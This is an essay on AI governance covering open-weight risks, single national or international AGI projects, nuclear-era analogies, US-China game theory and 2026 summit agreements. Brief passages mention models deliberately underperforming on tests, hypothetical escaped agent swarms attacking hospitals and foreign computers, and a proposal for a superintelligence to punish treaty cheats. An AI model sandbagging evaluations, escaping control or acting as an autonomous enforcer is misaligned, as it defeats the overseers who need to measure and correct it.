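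Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment with fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Delay helps most where defenders can act within months, as software companies often can. Societies need much longer to prepare for engineered diseases.

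Z.ai objects that restricted access determines who can prepare. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should also have advanced defensive tools. That is a fair criticism of letting a company choose the defenders, but publishing the weights gives attackers the same tools on the same day.

### Terrorists and great powers

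Keeping AI from a terrorist group is a different problem from keeping it from China, and few measures do both well.

| Measure | Against terrorists and criminals | Against a rival great power |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips and machines | Little use, since a published model needs few chips | The main tool, because training and running many large models takes enormous numbers of chips |
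| Protection of weights | Essential | Useful, but the rival may soon train an equal model |
| Limits on publishing weights | Essential, but only if every capable developer accepts them | Little use if the rival trains its own |
| Screening of customers | Useful for hosted models | Slows copying from outputs |

Terrorists usually can't train a frontier model, so they depend on someone else stealing or publishing one. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today. If the cost falls threefold a year, training it will still cost about $1.2 million in four years. But once somebody publishes a model with that capability, others only have to pay to run it. GLM-5.3 would fit on one server with eight H100s, half the number the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing its safeguards takes a few thousand dollars'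 worth of computing.

Criminals are already using such models. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

A leak matters less when the controls target China, because a thousand smuggled chips add little to what a superpower already has. But China can also build its own chip industry and has strong reasons to do so. The nuclear precedent fits this case badly because the Soviet Union was a founding member of the suppliers' group, and the two superpowers were restricting everyone else.

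That precedent fits the terrorist problem better. A published model that helps criminals attack banks or build a biological weapon could harm both the United States and China, so the two governments might agree on capabilities that no developer should publish. Chinese policy currently favours open models as a way to gain influence abroad. But Z.ai's two-week delay shows that at least one Chinese developer sees the danger, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

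## Should one national or international project build advanced AI?

Controls on chips and weights can reduce the number of organisations that build frontier AI, but those that remain would still race one another. A government could go further and allow only one project, which it would run alone or with other countries. One company might also end the race by force. In October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely that the industry had discussed. In one of them, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run AI.

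### The case for a single project

A company that stops to work on safety will probably lose its place to a domestic competitor. A single project would have no domestic competitors, and it could pool the companies' chips. Suppose four equal companies merge, and labour and compute matter equally for research, as in the formula Cotra uses. Four times the chips would double the speed of research even with no extra staff. The project could then spend half its time on safety and still advance as fast as one of the old companies. If bureaucracy slowed it by a third, it could spend only a quarter of its time on safety and keep that pace.

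Fewer projects also mean fewer chances of an accident. If four companies each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%, compared with 5% for one equally careful project. The real benefit is probably smaller, because companies train their models in similar ways and may all make the same mistake. It would disappear if a project with no competitors became careless. A single project would also be easier to secure, because it would have fewer networks and sites to protect from spies.

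### The case against

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found it very unclear whether centralising Western AI development would be good or bad, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They also could not say how it would affect the race with China. A larger American lead might reduce the pressure to race, or it might lead China to speed up or consider sabotage.

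Competing companies check one another to some extent. Customers and staff can leave for a competitor, and one company can use its models to look for faults in another's. Whoever ran the only project could secretly train its models to obey one person, and nobody else would have AI good enough to detect it. Secrecy would make this worse. METR was able to study Anthropic's research because the company gave it access, and over 1,200 employees of AI companies were able to sign an open letter about pacing. Staff on a classified project might go to prison for describing its faults in public.

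Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, takes the objection furthest. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments. Wide availability would spread power, but it would also give terrorists the same abilities.

A compromise would centralise only pretraining. One project would train the base models and license them to competing companies, and it could not sell anything else. Customers could still choose between companies, but each licensee could continue training the model with reinforcement learning, which may be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

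### A Manhattan Project for AI

For the Manhattan-style programme that Gibbons cites, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended long-term government contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies, and priority for their supplies. It did not propose merging the companies. President Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025 also invoked the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to give scientists AI tools that draw on the national laboratories' supercomputers and data.

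Others would go as far as public ownership. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer had argued the opposite in June in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, though earlier technologies could not improve themselves. A bigger problem with Ackerman's proposal is that nationalisation would take power from a few executives and give it to one president.

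Supporters of a national project usually assume that takeoff will be fast enough for a lead of months to be decisive, yet slow enough for the winner to use some of those months for safety. The government would also have to know how large its lead was. MIRI doubts it could, because models may deliberately do badly on tests and their abilities may grow faster than researchers can write new tests.

The Manhattan Project shows how hard it can be to stop such a project once it has begun. The United States started it largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944, an American intelligence team found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, then left the project, but hardly anyone else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested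 its first bomb in July. That month, about 70 scientists signed a petition urging restraint in using the bomb against Japan, but it did not reach President Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

The war with Japan gave leaders a new reason to continue, but momentum also contributed. The project had a single goal, an enormous investment to justify and enough secrecy to keep most people from questioning it. Even Truman did not receive a full briefing until thirteen days after he became president. A secret national AI project would have all three features. If American officials learned that China was much further behind than they had thought, they might have no one whose job was to suggest slowing down.

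The secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from learning how the bomb worked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the project with the British team, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, approved an official public account of it in August 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in translation. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the American plutonium reactors. Groves cut the passage from the second edition, but Soviet officials compared the two editions, and the cut drew their attention to the problem.

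In September 1944, two of the US government's chief science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years and one month after the American test, when many officials still thought a Soviet bomb was years away. This supports Toby Ord's warning against counting on a secret lead.

### A CERN for AI

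In 2017, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an AI version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the same comparison in February 2025 when she announced plans for very large shared data centres.

Seven European countries have since taken a step in that direction by launching EFAI, a non-profit laboratory in Paris. It has public computing time and €800 million in private pledges over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as over €1 billion and the expected start of work as the second quarter of 2027. The founders want to rely less on American and Chinese companies. The laboratory's budget is tiny by the standards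 of frontier AI, so it is unlikely to lead the field.

Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them. Each member has one vote on the governing council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. Governments could accept those terms because particle physics had little direct military or commercial value.

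When the research was more valuable, European countries cooperated less well. Members of Euratom, which began work in 1958, were supposed to develop nuclear power jointly. By the late 1960s Euratom's reactor research was in trouble, largely because France, West Germany and other members preferred to support their own industries.

High costs brought CERN's members together, and frontier AI is also expensive. But it has commercial value, as Euratom's reactors did, and could be far more useful to armies than those reactors. Sharing results openly, as CERN does, would also be dangerous if they included the weights of a frontier model. The comparison with CERN fits some kinds of safety research better, such as methods for detecting deception or verifying what chips compute. Countries lose little by sharing these methods, and all of them benefit if the methods work.

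A laboratory modelled on CERN suits a slow takeoff. CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, about seven years after scientists and diplomats began planning the laboratory in earnest. CERN also had no power to stop anyone else's research. In a fast takeoff, a CERN for AI that built frontier models would either arrive too late or add another competitor to the race.

### A Baruch Plan for AI

The race between countries would end only if one project had a monopoly. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium called MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would fund it, share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. The proposal assumes that a single unsupervised project could be disastrous, as it might be in a fast takeoff, so limiting most projects would not be enough.

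American officials had a similar idea in 1946. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led a committee on controlling atomic energy. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, decided that inspections would not be enough, because inspectors would have to guess at the purpose of any dangerous work that countries did themselves. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium from the mine onwards and do all the dangerous work itself.

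The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have plants too. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the report, enforcement depended more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch, who did not want to be a "messenger boy", made it much tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet alternative. The table's descriptions of the three plans come from Zaidi and Dafoe.

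| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | The international authority | Private companies, under licence or inspection | Left to each country |
| Dangerous work | The authority alone | The authority alone | No country may make or use bombs |
| Punishing violations | Little detail | Swift punishment, possibly atomic attack, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
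| American bombs | Given up in stages, at the end | Given up at the end, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |

The public argument was mostly about the veto. Baruch wanted to stop the Soviet Union from using its UN Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. Acheson and other critics thought this hardly mattered, because the only serious punishment for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and countries could go to war without the Council's permission. But Baruch had told Americans that removing this use of the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise. The threat of atomic punishment was also one-sided, since only the United States had atomic bombs.

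The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, said the Soviet Union's only two cards were what it knew about the bomb and how much uranium it had. Baruch's plan required it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything important. The Americans could then have left the deal with a useful list of targets. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before they could be sure nobody else was building any.

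In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved it. Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors, while American generals wanted atomic weapons to offset the large Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this was a single case and that a different shock could have changed the result, so the reasons behind each decision are more informative than the outcome.

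The order of steps in a handover would be a harder problem for an AI monopoly than for a nuclear one. A government could keep a copy of the model weights it handed over, which the United States could not have done with a bomb, so the authority would have to control the chips. It would also have to take them over faster than AI was advancing, or a country could finish building a superintelligence before the takeover was complete.

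The Acheson-Lilienthal report also placed too much hope in "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant mixing in other isotopes so that countries could use it for power but not easily for bombs. Other scientists criticised the idea at once, and it never worked well enough. The safeguards on a published AI model are likewise meant to allow useful work while preventing misuse, but users can remove them cheaply.

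Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly. The IAEA's creation supports this, but it came eleven years after Baruch's speech. The superpowers had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and over 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Partial measures that take that long would be of little use in a fast takeoff.

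### A monopoly for allies

OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023 that major governments could set up a project for existing AI efforts to join, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by July 2026 Sam Altman was proposing an international body that would supervise the companies without replacing them.

The most detailed recent design, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is narrower than Baruch's. Its founding members would be the United States and eight allies: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop AGI. China could join later. Countries that stayed out but stopped frontier training would get cheap access to the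 models and a share of the profits, while those that kept training would lose all AI-related trade with members.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the models or whether to release them, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not make them alone. The other eight founders would have 15% of the votes between them. If all eight agreed with the United States, they would reach 67%, just above the threshold.

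Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down all the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These protections would be weakest while a model was running, because its weights normally have to be decrypted then. American officials could try to copy the weights inside a data centre on American soil, then disconnect the switches.

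Forethought wants the project to train models three to ten times larger than companies otherwise would. This would bring AGI sooner, but the project would be far enough ahead to pause at dangerous moments. Forethought thinks pauses of even a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion. The plan makes sense only if rivals are that far behind and cannot steal the weights. Otherwise, the project will have shortened the time available for safety work.

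The model for this design is Intelsat, which countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with 61% of the shares, and other countries joined because they needed a worldwide network. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. A similar split might be dangerous in AI, unlike in satellites, if the rival projects raced to build superintelligence.

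### When companies hold the lead

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and factories it was offering to give up. Today it would first have to buy, hire or take over the AI companies, which have shareholders, foreign customers and staff who could resign. A hostile takeover might drive away the researchers who made the companies valuable. It would also take time, during which foreign companies would keep making progress.

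Domestic politics could delay an international project. In 1946 American scientists spent much of their energy debating whether civilians or the military should run the country's nuclear work, which left them less time to examine the plans for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think the quarrel also made international control more partisan. A fight over nationalising AI companies could likewise distract experts from plans for an international project and make those plans more partisan.

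Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the superpowers might have found a balanced bargain in 1946 if their forces had been more equal. The United States and China are more evenly matched in AI. Chinese AI companies are only months behind American ones and publish many of their models, so neither country would reveal as much in the first step as Baruch asked of the Soviet Union. This makes any agreement on AI easier to reach, but it helps an agreement to limit separate projects at least as much as one to merge them.

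American policy is moving towards supervising the companies while leaving them separate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the testing centre CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow.

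A regulator with those powers could stop all the American companies at once, which is the main safety benefit of a single project. The companies would still compete, and outsiders could compare their models. Regulation is clearly better than a monopoly for a government that expects a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, regulation might not be enough, because theft from any one of several companies could end the American lead. But a new national project would probably not be ready in time either, and Congress can give a regulator emergency powers much sooner than it can merge the industry.

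Even the regulator may be late. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the act in early 2027, those measures would start in the second half of 2028, later than the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher.

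## What could bring the United States and China to a deal?

American regulators cannot bind Chinese companies, which would slow down only if Beijing wanted them to. Whether Beijing wants that depends partly on what it expects Washington to do. Game theory, the study of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps show when a deal is possible.

### The race as a game

Suppose each government can either race to superintelligence or hold back. Each values winning the race at 100, coming second at 0, and a world in which both hold back at 60. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50 on average. Neither government sees any danger of losing control of AI.

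| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60 each | US 0, China 100 |
| **US races** | US 100, China 0 | 50 each |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 100 by racing and 60 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 50 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 50 each, when they would have got 60 each if both had held back. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back does little unless breaking it carries a penalty.

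Now suppose both governments come to believe that racing could end with nobody in control of the AI, which would be worth −100 to each. They put the chance of this at 30% if one country races and 40% if both do, because competition leaves less time to be careful. A country that races alone then has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
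| **US holds back** | 60 each | US −30, China 40 |
| **US races** | US 40, China −30 | −10 each |

Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does (60 against 40), but still prefers to race if the other races (−10 against −30). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. As in Carlsmith's example, mutual restraint can last without any punishment, but a race can also last.

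The outcome then depends on how confident each government is that the other will hold back. With these numbers, a government does better to hold back if it is more than 50% confident that the other will. The table shows how this threshold changes with the danger.

| Chance of losing control if one country races | If both race | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | No level is enough |
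| 25% | 35% | 69% |
| 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 27% |

Governments can therefore get closer to a deal by learning more about the danger or by finding better ways to check on each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman wants shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust.

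A deal requires both governments to believe the danger is real. If Washington accepts the 30% figure but Beijing thinks the risk is negligible, Beijing will race regardless, and Washington's best reply is to race too. *MAD problem*, an article on AI diplomacy, describes a suspicion in China that American companies use safety concerns to control how the technology develops. A test that Chinese researchers can run themselves may therefore persuade Beijing more than an American warning.

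Fear of losing the race also makes restraint harder. The same article quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in April that if America doesn't win in AI, "then it's game over". If second place is worth −80 instead of 0, the confidence needed at the 30% danger level rises from 50% to 72%. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* describes a less drastic competition over how societies think, work and make decisions, with no single superweapon to be won. If winning is worth only 70, a 6% chance of losing control is enough to make restraint the best response to the other side's restraint, compared with 20% when winning is worth 100.

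### How competition lowers caution

Governments that race must also decide how careful to be. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

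Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will overtake if s is greater than d/e, so the highest safety level that keeps the leader ahead is d/e, up to a maximum of 1.

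With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 60%. If the lead also doubles, the chance falls to 20%. A deal that guaranteed the loser a share of the benefits could therefore make AI safer even if it didn't limit anyone's research.

In the model, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose enmity is 1 and every capability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both capabilities, the average chance rises to 67%, because teams in a close race cut their safety to almost nothing.

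This is a reason for caution about talks in which Washington and Beijing compare their progress without agreeing on limits. The model leaves out agreements, so it gives no reason to reject inspections. It also assumes that both teams judge the risk correctly, which real governments may not do.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested using that agreement as the basis for official talks on military AI. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

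At the Washington summit, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House fact sheet on the summit does not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

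On 19 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for superintelligence but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a second understanding, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

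The Chinese accounts differ from the American ones mostly in what they omit. The September column below draws on *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The November entries draw on *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
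|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using a term both leaders had agreed on | An "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange (September) | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails (November) | Both leaders want at least a minimum | No mention |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans always involved | No mention, but Xi wants AI to stay under human control |

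The September accounts differ only in wording, but the November accounts differ more seriously. Xi's general remark is compatible with everything Trump and Bessent described, but American officials could not cite a Chinese statement of the Shenzhen understandings if they later accused China of breaking them.

Neither summit produced a treaty, so neither government has a new legal duty to limit AI. The military understanding is also vague. An officer who approves a thousand targets in a minute counts as "involved", and each army can decide for itself which actions are "major". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Even if it worked perfectly, both countries could still train any model they liked.

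Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, extending them to chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. That is reasonable for a rule about who decides to launch an attack, but a rule about training AI would directly affect who wins that competition.

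Trump's opposition to AI guardrails has softened a little. On the morning of the September summit, he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and said China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi urged safeguards that day, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). By November, Trump favoured minimum guardrails, though he still opposed strong regulation.

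Most forecasters had expected a result this modest. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement in Washington. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against relying on the two leaders to slow AI down, but also against ruling it out. So far the advice against relying on them has held up better. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concluded after the September summit that neither government intended to slow down.

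The case for optimism is that regular contact can continue after the goodwill from a summit fades. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who thinks working-level talks and crisis channels could make the relationship more durable. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in December and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

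### The hotline comparison

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important messages. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line, a pair of teleprinters, which opened that August.

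When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were suddenly heading towards the fighting. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. But the hotline did not limit weapons, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

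An AI channel could prevent the same kind of misunderstanding. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese hospitals, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. Washington could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers stop the agents. The channel would also be useful if governments started sabotaging each other's AI projects, since victims may blame the wrong country.

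However, the 1963 line connected leaders who commanded their countries' nuclear forces. In an AI incident, a private company may know what has happened days before its government does, and may not want to report it. The government may then hesitate to warn the other country, because doing so would reveal what its own country's AI can do. A call may also go unanswered, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

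A less famous agreement from 1971 is a better model. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The promise gave officials an agreed reason to send a message. Washington and Beijing could similarly list the events that require a warning, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or AI agents that have escaped and are attacking foreign computers.

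Americans tend to remember the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis as the start of a safer rivalry, but a Chinese official may remember that the Soviet Union later collapsed. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that the superpowers took more than a decade after the crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

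### Threatening China's trade

If talks alone won't produce limits, the United States could try economic pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. Their earlier article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (March 2025), called collaboration the rational American response after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American models.

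Their claim about second place is plausible. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the September summit that fairness meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" and that neither country should stand above the other, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert quoted in *MAD problem*, traces Chinese wariness partly to the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century. Japan's resentment of its smaller share under the Washington Naval Treaty also supports the claim.

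The stag hunt shows why the terms matter. Suppose a deal that kept China in second place were worth only 30 to China instead of 60. Racing alone would give China 40, so it would race even if it were certain that the United States would hold back. The United States could remove this incentive by offering a better deal or by reducing China's payoff from racing alone by more than 10.

A threat can also help when the terms are fair. If China would lose 10 in trade by racing, the confidence it needs in American restraint falls from 50% to 25%. In the original prisoner's dilemma, where China sees no danger in AI, the loss would have to exceed 40. Throttling is therefore much more promising when China is already worried about AI.

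China can also retaliate. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China answered with 125% tariffs and restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets. In May both governments cut their tariffs sharply. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* points out that China now depends less on the American market and has shown it will withhold critical minerals. A threat that also hurts American industry is hard to sustain for the years a slowdown might last.

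Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues against linking AI safety to trade, because existential risks should not become bargaining chips. The article also notes that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. Trade threats would seem to confirm this suspicion and might make Beijing less willing to believe American evidence about the danger of AI. That loss of credibility could outweigh the pressure the threats add.

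A threat also has to be conditional. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, favours pairing targeted dialogue with maximum pressure. But China would have no reason to hold back if the pressure continued whatever it did. The November chip controls were not tied to any Chinese promise about AI safety, so they are a poor test of Goldstein and Salib's idea. To test it properly, Washington would have to name the limits it wanted, accept the same limits itself and lift the restrictions if China complied.

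### Punishment by the AI itself

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that governments and companies publicly agree that anyone who breaks an AI deal should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence that shared human values would learn of this norm from its training data, and could punish the people who had cheated to build it, or refuse to reward them. Cheats would have to worry about this even if no other country caught them.

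In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lone cheat gets 100, while each country gets 60 if both keep the deal. Keeping the deal becomes the better choice if there is more than a 40% chance that the AI would deny the cheat any benefit. If the AI would also impose a penalty that left the cheat at −50, a 27% chance is enough. The proposal costs almost nothing and needs no inspectors, and Manheim claims only that it would shift incentives at the margin.

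But a government would try to build an AI that obeyed it. Manheim replies that an AI indifferent to promises would be untrustworthy, and therefore disastrous for its creators too. That may be true, but an AI could ignore a treaty and still follow its owner's orders, as a loyal soldier might. A government confident enough to cheat would probably also be confident that it could train such an AI. It could remove the norm from the training data or train the model to disregard it.

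The AI would also have to decide who had cheated. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over whether the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty, and an AI treaty would produce harder cases. Giving the AI the power to judge such a dispute and punish a nuclear-armed state would conflict with the principle Xi stated in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control.

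## What could be done without slowing AI?

If the United States and China reach no deal and companies keep racing, governments can still make their societies more resilient. They can help fix software flaws, prepare for engineered diseases and settle legal questions before AI makes them urgent. A related strategy, which Nick Bostrom named differential technological development, is to speed up protective technologies so they arrive before the dangerous ones. Most of this work needs no treaty and would be useful even if AI progress stalled.

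### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that aligning AI is only one of many problems that fast progress would bring. Their case starts with research labour. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of AI labour grows about 25-fold, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI matches human researchers, AI labour would account for most of the growth in total research effort.

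In their conservative scenario, growth then slows to fivefold a year, which still multiplies research effort by about ten million in a decade. They estimate that a century's worth of technology would take only a 600-fold increase in effort, or about 10,000-fold after a generous allowance for slow experiments. If equipment instead matters as much as labour, as in Cotra's formula for AI research, and nobody adds more equipment, ten million times the labour is equivalent to about 3,200 times the effort, which still exceeds the 600-fold estimate. But more labour cannot make a five-year drug trial finish in five months, so mathematics and software would advance much faster than medicine.

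Human decisions would not speed up either. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925–2025 happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the first bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

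### What cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence could be left to solve problems that will probably come late, such as nanotechnology. This plan fails for dangers that come earlier. A would-be dictator, for example, needs only AI good enough to replace soldiers and officials, and would then control whatever superintelligence came next.

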